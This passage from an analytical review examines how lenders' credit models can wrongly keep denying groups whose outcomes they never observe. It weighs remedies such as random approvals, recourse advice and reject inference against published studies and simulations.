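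Bhutta and colleagues tested whether lenders treat similar applicants differently because of race, so their result does not show that the credit scores were accurate. If a score underrated a group, adjusting for it would make the resulting denials look justified. Bhutta and colleagues also left out applicants without a valid credit score, who are the people most likely to face the problem Bouyamourn and Tolbert describe.

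### The number of people without credit records

Chien and colleagues wrote that about 26 million US consumers face a "catch 22" in which they need a credit history to get a loan and a loan to build a credit history. The number comes from a 2015 CFPB report, which estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in December 2010.

The CFPB has since cut that estimate almost in half. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) puts the number at 13.5 million for 2010 and 7.0 million for 2020. The original estimate was too high because its data left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. A smaller error had the opposite effect, because the 2015 report counted people as having a record when their file contained only lenders' inquiries, which do not show how someone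 uses credit.

| Share of US adults | 2010, original estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A credit score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction mostly moved people from the first row to the second. They had a record, but it was too thin or too old to produce a score, so a lender that relies on scores might still reject them. The correction barely changed the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010, lowering it from 19.3% to 18.4%. The share itself then fell to 12.5% by 2020. That was about 32 million people, still more than the 26 million whom Chien and colleagues mention.

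These counts include people who have never applied for a loan, so they don't measure how many are caught in the cycle. They also compare the adult population at two dates without following individuals. Some adults without records in 2010 had died by 2020, and some people counted in 2020 were not yet adults in 2010. In 2020, 5.9% of adults had no score because their records contained no recent activity. Some of them once had credit, so a person can lose a score as well as gain one.

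*Becoming Credit Visible* (Brevoort and Kambara, 2017) examined how more than a million people acquired their first credit record, 77% of them before age 25. The most common first entry was a credit card (38%), followed by a student loan (16%). Few of those cards required a cash deposit as security, so lenders had been willing to give unsecured credit to many people with no credit history. They were more cautious with older applicants, requiring deposits on about 15% of first cards for people in their thirties, compared with 2.5% for people under 25.

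About a quarter of people got their first credit record with help, through an account they shared with someone else, such as a parent's credit card. This was less common in poorer neighborhoods. For another 15%, the first entry was something other than a loan, such as an unpaid medical bill, which usually makes it harder to borrow. The study used the CFPB's older data, so it would have missed some existing records. Because it included only people who eventually got a record, it doesn't show how many never do.

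### Trying another lender

A mortgage denial is a decision about one application. García and Garriga point out that the public data don't track people from one lender to the next, so someone denied by one lender may have bought a home with a loan from another.

Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues (2024) studied this search in *Searching for Approval*, using US mortgage records linked to credit reports, which list each time a lender checked the applicant's credit. Lenders can reach different conclusions about the same person. One may fail to verify a job because the applicant's manager doesn't answer the phone, while another gets through. While someone is shopping for a loan, credit bureaus don't show recent mortgage applications to other lenders, so a second lender assesses the applicant without seeing the first application.

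But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that borrowers find each additional search as burdensome as paying an extra 0.3 percentage points of interest, or about $30 a month on an average loan. People who expect to be rejected have less reason to look for a better rate, because they may not get the loan even if they find one. Someone with a 50% chance of approval is as willing to accept an expensive offer as someone who is sure of approval but finds searching twice as burdensome. Lenders can take advantage of this by charging more.

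Agarwal and colleagues used their model to simulate a market in which half the lenders reject a group at twice the rate of the other half. Average mortgage rates rose by 0.29 percentage points. Borrowers from the group paid more even at lenders that treated their applications fairly, because those lenders knew that the borrowers had fewer alternatives. Competition among lenders can therefore get a rejected borrower a loan, but at a higher rate. Such figures cover only people who eventually got a mortgage, so they leave out anyone who gave up.

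Many people succeed by returning to the lender that turned them down. Freddie Mac (2022) surveyed 1,531 people whose mortgage applications had failed in the previous four years. Of those who later got a mortgage, 78% said they had reapplied to the same lender. These borrowers were more likely to have had a problem they could fix quickly, such as missing documents. People who had not been approved more often mentioned low credit scores, past credit problems or the cost of a down payment, and only 17% of them expected to go back to the same lender.

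The 78% is a share of those who succeeded, so it doesn't show how many denied applicants eventually got a mortgage. The survey suggests that denials for missing paperwork are easier to reverse than denials for a poor credit record.

### When every lender makes the same mistake

Suppose three lenders each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, one in eight people who apply to all three is rejected by all of them. If they use the same score and threshold, they make the same decision about each person, so half are rejected by all three.

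Bouyamourn and Tolbert extend their model to many banks that charge different rates but share the same mistaken belief about the minority group. The banks with the lowest rates refuse to lend to the group, while those that charge above a certain rate will lend. Competition among these lenders pushes the group's rate down to that threshold, but not to the mainstream rate. If the shared belief is mistaken enough, even the bank with the highest rate refuses, and nobody in the group can borrow.

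A single bank with a more accurate belief would change this. In the home-ownership example, the lender that had stopped lending to renters never found out that their repayment rate had risen to 0.90. A competitor that had kept lending to renters would earn an average of $100 on each loan and have good reason to continue. If the competitor reports its loans to a credit bureau, the first lender can see how the renters it rejected repaid elsewhere and correct its estimate without lending to them.

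It would have to allow for the higher interest rates some of them paid, which can make a loan harder to repay. A lender that specializes in applicants other lenders rejected may also see worse results than it would from the group as a whole. Agarwal and colleagues found that borrowers who had searched more were more likely to fall behind on payments, even when their recorded information was the same.

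The most expensive lenders often don't share repayment information with other lenders. Brevoort and Kambara note that payday and car-title lenders typically don't report their loans to the main credit bureaus. If a borrower defaults, however, a debt collector may report the unpaid debt. Other lenders then see these borrowers' defaults but not their repayments, which could support a mistaken belief that everyone in the group is a poor risk.

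Mortgage lenders also share software. Bhutta and colleagues found that nearly 90% of applications for standard 30-year loans within the size limits of the government-backed programs went through one of three systems, run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA. If one of these systems underrated people with a certain kind of record, many lenders would receive the same wrong recommendation about the same applicant.

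Lenders can approve a loan that the software does not recommend, and many set stricter standards than the software does. Bhutta and colleagues found that strictness varied widely among the 100 largest lenders. The least strict of them had almost no unexplained gap in denials between minority and White applicants, so an applicant's choice of lender can matter even when lenders use the same software.

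Shared software can also spread a correction quickly. When Fannie Mae's system began to recognize rent payments in applicants' bank records, every lender using it gained access to that evidence. Lenders didn't each have to learn from their own loans that some renters with little credit history were good risks.

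## Approving some rejected applicants, and telling applicants what to change

A lender that keeps denying a group may be able to learn from a competitor's loans. If no competitor lends to the group, or none reports its results, the lender has to produce the evidence itself. Chien and colleagues propose two safeguards. *Exploration* means approving some applicants the model would reject, to learn whether they repay. *Recourse* means telling rejected applicants which feasible changes would lead to approval.

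### Choosing whom to approve at random

*Uniform exploration* gives every rejected applicant the same small chance of a loan, such as 1%. The lender doesn't need to know which group its model has scored wrongly, so these loans can reach groups nobody thought to examine.

However, approving some rejected applicants reaches small groups slowly. Chien and colleagues warn that if a group makes up 1% of rejected applicants and the lender approves 1% of all rejected applicants, it should expect to wait 100 periods for its first loan to the group. This assumes about 100 rejections per period, which gives 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 loans to the group per period. A lender that rejected 10,000 people per period would make one such loan per period on average.

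*Weighted exploration* favors the applicants with the lowest scores. Chien and colleagues describe the chance of approval as inversely proportional to the predicted probability of repayment, so an applicant predicted at 0.20 is twice as likely to get a loan as one at 0.40. (Their printed formula can give values above 1, so it can't be the probability they intended.) They reason that people just below the threshold may be approved anyway when the lender refits its model, while people far below it probably won't be.

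Weighting is expensive if the low scores are accurate. In the running example, the lender loses $20 on average by lending to an applicant with a 0.84 probability of repaying, and $1,300 on average if that probability is 0.20.

### The price of finding out

Suppose 15 people who would once have owned homes now rent, and renters as a group repay at a rate of 48/55, or about 0.873, instead of 0.84. The lender wants firm evidence before it changes its policy. It will accept a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that renters have improved, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing if they have reached 0.873. With p₀ = 0.84 and p₁ = 48/55, it needs about

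n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 730

test loans. If renters still repay at a rate of 0.84, these loans lose an expected $14,600. If renters have improved, the loans earn about $33,000, so the test pays for itself.

The wait may be a bigger obstacle than the money. A lender with 1,000 applicants a month, 550 of them renters, would take 11 years to make 730 loans to renters if it approved 1% of them, and just over a year if it approved 10%.

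A less cautious lender could approve renters sooner. It could add each test loan to its 40 old records on renters and refit the model. After 18 test loans, its estimate would be above 0.85 if at least 16 borrowers had repaid. The chance of that is 59% if renters have improved and 43% if they haven't, so 18 loans provide very little evidence of improvement. But the lender can reasonably act on weak evidence, because approving renters by mistake would cost only $20 per loan and it would soon discover the mistake, which it wouldn't if it denied them by mistake.

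### Telling applicants what to change

Chien and colleagues write recourse as a search for the cheapest sufficient change. For an applicant with features x, the lender finds the change a that minimizes

cost(a; x), subject to ŷ(x + a) = 1 and a ∈ A(x).

The first condition requires that the model approve the applicant after the change. The second limits the advice to feasible changes. For instance, an applicant can increase their savings by $500 but perhaps not by $100,000, and they can't change their age at will.

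Telling applicants what to change can correct an error like the one in the simulation's faulty model. The true log-odds of repayment were x₁ + x₂ + z − 0.5, where z marks the subgroup, but the model used −3 instead of 1 as the coefficient on z. It therefore gives a subgroup member with x₁ and x₂ of zero log-odds of −3.5 and denies them. To pass the lender's 50% threshold, the applicant would be told to raise x₁ by just over 3.5. Doing so would raise their true repayment probability to 98% from 62%, which was already above the threshold. The applicant has to make a large and unnecessary effort, but the lender finally sees subgroup members repay, and the coefficient on z rises.

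This works only if applicants can change enough. In one test, when Chien and colleagues capped x₁ at 1.5, subgroup members could win approval and the model corrected itself. When they capped it at 1, no feasible change was large enough, and the denials continued.

Which feature applicants change also matters. In the simulation, they changed x₁ and stayed in the subgroup, so their loans supplied evidence about it. But if a renter gets a loan by buying a home, the lender records a loan to an owner and learns nothing about renters. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that recourse may fail to correct the model when applicants change the feature that led to the denials.

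### Tests of both safeguards

Chien and colleagues tested the safeguards in eight simulated settings, running each system ten times for 12 periods. They created the censoring by removing from the first training sample every subgroup member who had repaid. They did not test the safeguards on censoring caused by a feature shift, so the results apply to shifts only to the extent that a shift leaves the model with a similar error.

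The table shows their basic setting, in which x₁, x₂ and z all directly affect repayment.

| Safeguard | Subgroup applications approved | True AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.671 |
| Uniform exploration | 14.6% | 0.738 |
| Weighted exploration | 21.3% | 0.744 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 0.727 |
| Recourse and uniform exploration | 53.0% | 0.738 |
| System never censored | 58.6% | 0.777 |

Recourse leads to many more approvals than exploration, but the simulation assumes that every rejected applicant follows the advice and reapplies in the next period. Only 8% of applicants shared their bank data with Auxmoney, which suggests that real applicants are less responsive.

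The approval rates are also hard to compare because they count applications, and rejected people kept reapplying in the systems with safeguards but apparently not in the two without them. This would explain why uniform exploration lowered the approval rate across all applications from 24.2% to 18.6%, even though it only adds approvals.

The true AUC better reflects what the lender learned, and it gives a different ranking. Recourse alone had a lower true AUC than uniform exploration in seven of the eight settings. Many people got loans through recourse because they had changed, but the model still misjudged people who hadn't. In one of the seven settings, labeled "german", exploration reached an AUC of 0.986, while a system that had never been censored reached 0.678. That result is so implausible that it may be an error.

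#### Where the text and the table disagree

In Chien and colleagues' table, weighted exploration approved more of the subgroup than uniform exploration in five of the eight settings, although their text says it did so in all of them. In a setting where subgroup membership had no effect on repayment, weighted exploration approved 1.2% of the subgroup's applications, while uniform exploration approved 12.3%.

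Of the 1,200 people who applied in that setting, 428 still had no loan at the end under uniform exploration, compared with 825 under weighted exploration, but weighting may not be the reason. Both methods were supposed to approve 1% of rejected applicants each period. At that rate, random approvals could add no more than about 78 loans on average, even if the model rejected everybody. Yet uniform exploration led to 772 approvals, about 350 more than in the system that was never censored. This fits an exploration rate near 10%. The weighted version seems to have approved hardly anyone beyond those the model chose. If so, the comparison is mostly between many random approvals and few, and the benefits of uniform exploration require more random approvals than the stated 1% suggests.

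The evidence for weighting is better in the basic setting, where weighted exploration approved a larger share of the subgroup's applications but left more people without a loan overall (526, compared with 447). One would expect this result when the model has given the wrongly denied group very low scores. If the group were just below the threshold, weighting would send most of the test loans to other people.

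The paper also says that all the safeguards recover from censoring, by which it means that some of the subgroup gets loans. This standard is easy to meet, because random approvals alone could produce an approval rate of 1.2% without any improvement in the model.

#### When following the advice does harm

Recourse benefits a lender most when the changes it recommends make people more likely to repay. In the basic setting, following the advice raised applicants' true probability of repaying by an average of 21.7 percentage points. When the model used a stand-in for one of the two features that affect repayment, the gain was 12.4 points. In another setting, where neither of the features applicants could change affected repayment directly, it was 3.2 points.

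In the "german" setting, applicants who followed the advice became 32.0 points less likely to repay. Chien and colleagues don't discuss this result. Two features in that setting raise the chance of repayment and two lower it, so the advice must have moved at least one of them in the wrong direction, either directly or by changing another feature that affects it.

### When many people follow the same advice

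Advice can also become outdated before an applicant reapplies. In the basic setting, 20.3% of the applicants who followed the advice were still denied when they reapplied, because the lender had refitted its model. The share was 48.7% when neither changeable feature directly affected repayment. A lender can prevent this by guaranteeing approval to anyone who follows its advice, but then it bears the risk that the advice was bad.

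*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) describes how advice to rejected applicants can itself change the applicant data. The lender then trains its next model on a mix of applicants who followed the advice and applicants who didn't, and the line between approval and denial may move.

For example, suppose 60 applicants have a savings account and repay at a rate of 0.90, while 40 have none and repay at a rate of 0.75. The lender approves the 60 and tells the rest to open an account. They all do so, but it doesn't change how they handle money. Account holders now repay at an average rate of

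0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.84,

which is below the threshold of 0.85. After refitting, the lender denies all 100, including the 60 it used to approve. If opening an account really made people save, and the 40 came to repay at a rate of 0.90 as well, the advice would stay valid.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies applicants who compete for a fixed number of places. If a lender has money for 60 loans and 100 people apply, 40 will be rejected no matter how much they all improve, and the score needed for approval rises as they improve. Jabbari proposes choosing both who gets advice and what score each person should aim for. In experiments, individual targets made the advice more likely to succeed but required more of applicants. A common target generally balanced these better when the lender could accept a low or medium success rate.

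*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a method for training a system to give advice that should remain valid for a set period, even as other people act on theirs. This advice would suit changes that take time, like saving for a deposit, because an applicant could reapply months later and still rely on the original target.

### What random approvals have revealed

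Real examples of random approval are rare. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on 1,967 small loans that Monedo approved at random in Spain, and they know of only one other group of studies with comparable data. Their sample suggests that Monedo was right about most of the people it rejected.

A common shortcut is to add rejected applicants to the training data and label them all bad risks. When Kozodoi and colleagues tried this, the scorecard's AUC on the random sample fell from 0.798 to 0.668. The random sample suggests that 73% to 84% of those rejected were bad risks. If so, the shortcut mislabels the other 16% to 27%, and the model learns to reject good borrowers who resemble them.

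Their own method is more selective. It first sets aside the rejected applicants who are most and least like accepted borrowers. A simple model then assigns outcomes to the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and a more flexible model trains on the enlarged data. This raised the AUC to 0.817. When the lender approved the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants, the share of bad loans fell from 23.9% to 22.1%.

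That is a useful gain for the lender, but the method is poorly suited to ending censoring. A group that never gets loans may differ greatly from accepted borrowers, so the first step could remove it. If any of its members remain, a model trained on accepted borrowers assigns their outcomes, and that model may already have misjudged the group.

Kozodoi and colleagues' test includes rejected applicants, with assumed outcomes for them. Using this test to choose an acceptance rate raised the expected return by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents from better training.

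The study doesn't report what the random loans cost Monedo. Its business analysis assumes a $375 loan, 17.33% interest and a 50% loss on the amount owed after a default. Under these assumptions, a repaid loan earns $65 and a default loses $155, so the random loans would have lost an average of about $80 each, or $158,000 in total. That estimate is probably too high, because the same assumptions imply that Monedo's ordinary loans also lost money.

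For $158,000, a lender would learn a lot about its applicants as a whole but little about small groups. A group making up 2% of applicants would receive about 39 of the 1,967 loans. If 84% of those loans were repaid, the estimated repayment rate would have a standard error of about six percentage points, too large to tell whether the group's true rate was above or below a threshold of 0.85.

A platform with more applicants would learn faster. The LendingClub data that Mansouri used include 337,277 applications rejected in 2012. Approving a random 1% of them would have given the platform repayment data on about 3,400 more loans.

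#### Exploring only near the line

*Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a Philippine lender that limited its risk by randomizing approval only for borderline applicants. The lender made three-month loans to small businesses on the outskirts of Manila at an annual interest rate of 60%. A scoring model classified applicants as creditworthy, uncreditworthy or marginal, and the lender approved marginal applicants with a probability set in advance.

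This design would suit the renters in the running example, whose score of 0.84 is just below the threshold. It would not help a group that a model wrongly places far below the threshold, such as the simulated subgroup with a predicted repayment probability of 3%. Weighted exploration is better suited to groups far below the threshold than to those just below it.

### Newer methods for learning from partial evidence

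Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit the bad loans that can result from approving applicants to learn whether they repay. When a combination of features has enough recorded outcomes, their method uses the fitted model. For other combinations, it approves as many applicants as it can while keeping the expected share of bad loans among all approvals below a chosen cap.

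In the running example, the lender approves 60 owners and expects 2.4 defaults. If it caps defaults at 10% of loans, it could also approve four renters, because even if all four defaulted, the total would be 6.4 defaults in 64 loans. At four renters per round of 100 applicants, it would need more than 180 rounds to make 730 test loans, so the cap limits the lender's losses but makes wrongly denied people wait longer.

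Keswani and colleagues proved that the method explores every group and that its decisions approach those of the best rule within the cap. They tested it on two standard data sets, one of them German credit records. The method found more of the good risks in every group, with a small loss in performance.

#### Assuming the worst about rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues, in their work on performative prediction, propose a method that needs no random approvals. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability of repayment. It then fits its model to a pessimistic estimate of the error,

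ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where ℓ₀ is the model's error if the applicant would default and Δ is how much larger the error is if the applicant would repay.

Their earlier example, in which the lender rejects everyone of type −1 although they would all repay, shows what this can achieve. The model's one adjustable number, θ, works best at 0, but ordinary refitting raises it to its maximum.

If the lender knows nothing about type −1, then l = 0 and u = 1, and the pessimistic method gives a θ of about 0.105. That is far closer to the best value and keeps the error small, but any positive θ still rejects everyone of type −1. If the lender knows that at least one in nine of them would repay, the method gives a θ of exactly 0 and everyone gets a loan, which ends the censoring.

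Evidence from other lenders or an earlier period could supply such limits. Valdrighi and colleagues also show how a lender can tighten these limits using its own past approvals, as long as repayment rates don't change too quickly. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining on everyone's outcomes.

#### Checking whether groups are treated alike

Filling in missing outcomes can also distort comparisons between groups. In their work on long-term fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues show that when a lender uses predictions in place of rejected applicants' outcomes, its estimate of the gap in repayment rates between two groups is

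true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is the share of each group the lender rejects and ε is its average prediction error for those rejected. If it rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, and underestimates repayment among rejected applicants by ten percentage points in both, two equally reliable groups will appear to be four points apart. Being equally wrong about both groups is not enough to make the comparison fair.

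Their learning algorithm addresses this by rewarding approvals that make the predictions for rejected applicants more reliable. In partly simulated tests, it performed almost as well as a system with access to everyone's outcome.

### Objections to lending at random

The most serious objection is that a loan can hurt the borrower. Chien and colleagues point out that defaulting damages a borrower's credit record and can block future loans. Applicants can refuse an offer, but they may take it as a sign that the lender believes they can repay. Weighted exploration makes this problem worse because it directs loans to the people with the highest predicted risk of default.

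Denying people also does harm, and under censoring the lender doesn't know how many it is wrongly denying. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) model how a loan can help a borrower, for example by paying for training that leads to a raise, or hurt them by becoming a burdensome debt. They find that a policy that gives more weight to fairness can eventually leave both the lender and the disadvantaged group better off, if approving people at the lender's break-even point makes them cheaper to serve later than rejecting them would. That supports approving people near the threshold, but not lending to someone whose real repayment probability is 0.20. The model also assumes that the lender already knows repayment probabilities, which a censoring lender does not.

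A lender can reduce the harm by making test loans small, limiting them to borderline applicants and telling borrowers that the loan is part of a test. But people may repay $200 more reliably than $2,000, so results from small loans may not apply to larger ones.

A second objection is that random approval treats identical people differently. Chien and colleagues say its legality depends on the context. They suggest that people may see it as fair in lending, but that randomizing predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend could violate the right to equal treatment under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by coin flip. In lending, one reply is that uniform exploration gives every rejected applicant the same chance of approval, while a model that always denies them gives them no chance. Weighted exploration is harder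 to defend as fair because applicants' chances differ.

Chien and colleagues also note that lenders may have to explain denials, and that random selection is hard to justify to an applicant who was not selected. The lender could still give an accurate reason, because everyone it denied scored below the threshold. It would be harder to explain why another applicant with the same score got a loan.

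Finally, applicants may try to exploit the system. Someone who applies 12 times with a 1% chance each time has about an 11% chance of at least one approval. Limiting each person to one draw per year would mostly solve this. Under weighted exploration, people could also improve their chances by making themselves look worse, a problem that uniform exploration avoids.

### Choosing a safeguard for each kind of change

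The cost of exploration depends on how far the old estimate is from the truth. The table applies the 730-loan calculation to four changes in the running example. In each case the lender still scores recorded renters at 0.84.

| What changed | True repayment rate of recorded renters | Test loans needed | Expected loss if the old score is right | Profit forgone per 100 applicants if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
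| The whole field goes blank | 0.912 | 137 | $2,700 | $12,400 |
| Fifteen would-be buyers rent | 0.873 | 730 | $14,600 | $2,500 |
| Ten owners stay silent | 0.864 | 1,380 | $27,600 | $1,400 |
| Four owners' fields go blank | 0.851 | 6,850 | $137,000 | $80 |

The smallest mistake is the most expensive to detect. In the last row, a lender making correct decisions would need more than 170,000 applicants to recover the possible cost of the test, so it has little financial reason to run the test.

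When fewer people can afford homes, exploration is usually the better safeguard. Telling renters to buy a home would be useless, and reweighting the lender's old records would not help because they contain nobody like the new renters. If the model also uses savings or existing debts, the lender can recommend changes to those, and the resulting loans would still go to renters.

When a field disappears, the lender should first look for the fault in its data, because it can blank the same field in old records to show the problem without making any test loans. Recourse can help if the lender shows applicants the data it has on them. A homeowner listed as a renter can then point out the mistake.

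Recourse is most useful when owners have chosen not to disclose that they own a home. Disclosing it takes little effort and doesn't require any change in their circumstances. The lender needs to tell them that it treats a blank answer as renting, and what proof of ownership it will accept. Owners without proof can't follow this advice, so the lender would still need test loans or other evidence to reach them.

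When verification is expensive, the lender can check a random sample of claims instead of making random loans. Twenty checks at $15 each cost $300 and take days, while a test loan may take months or years to show whether the borrower repays. If the sample confirms that only 5% of claims are true, making more loans to the whole group would not help the few real owners. They need a cheaper check or the option to pay for one themselves.

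In the simulation of a shifted feature, the model wrongly gave a whole subgroup very low scores. Approving only those rejected applicants who scored near the threshold would miss such a group, and approving rejected applicants uniformly at random might take years to reach it. A lender could list the groups that have had no approvals and make a fixed number of test loans in each. However, it would have to choose from hundreds of possible groups, and many of the denials would prove correct. A temporary subsidy or guarantee could cover the losses if the lender would not take the risk alone.
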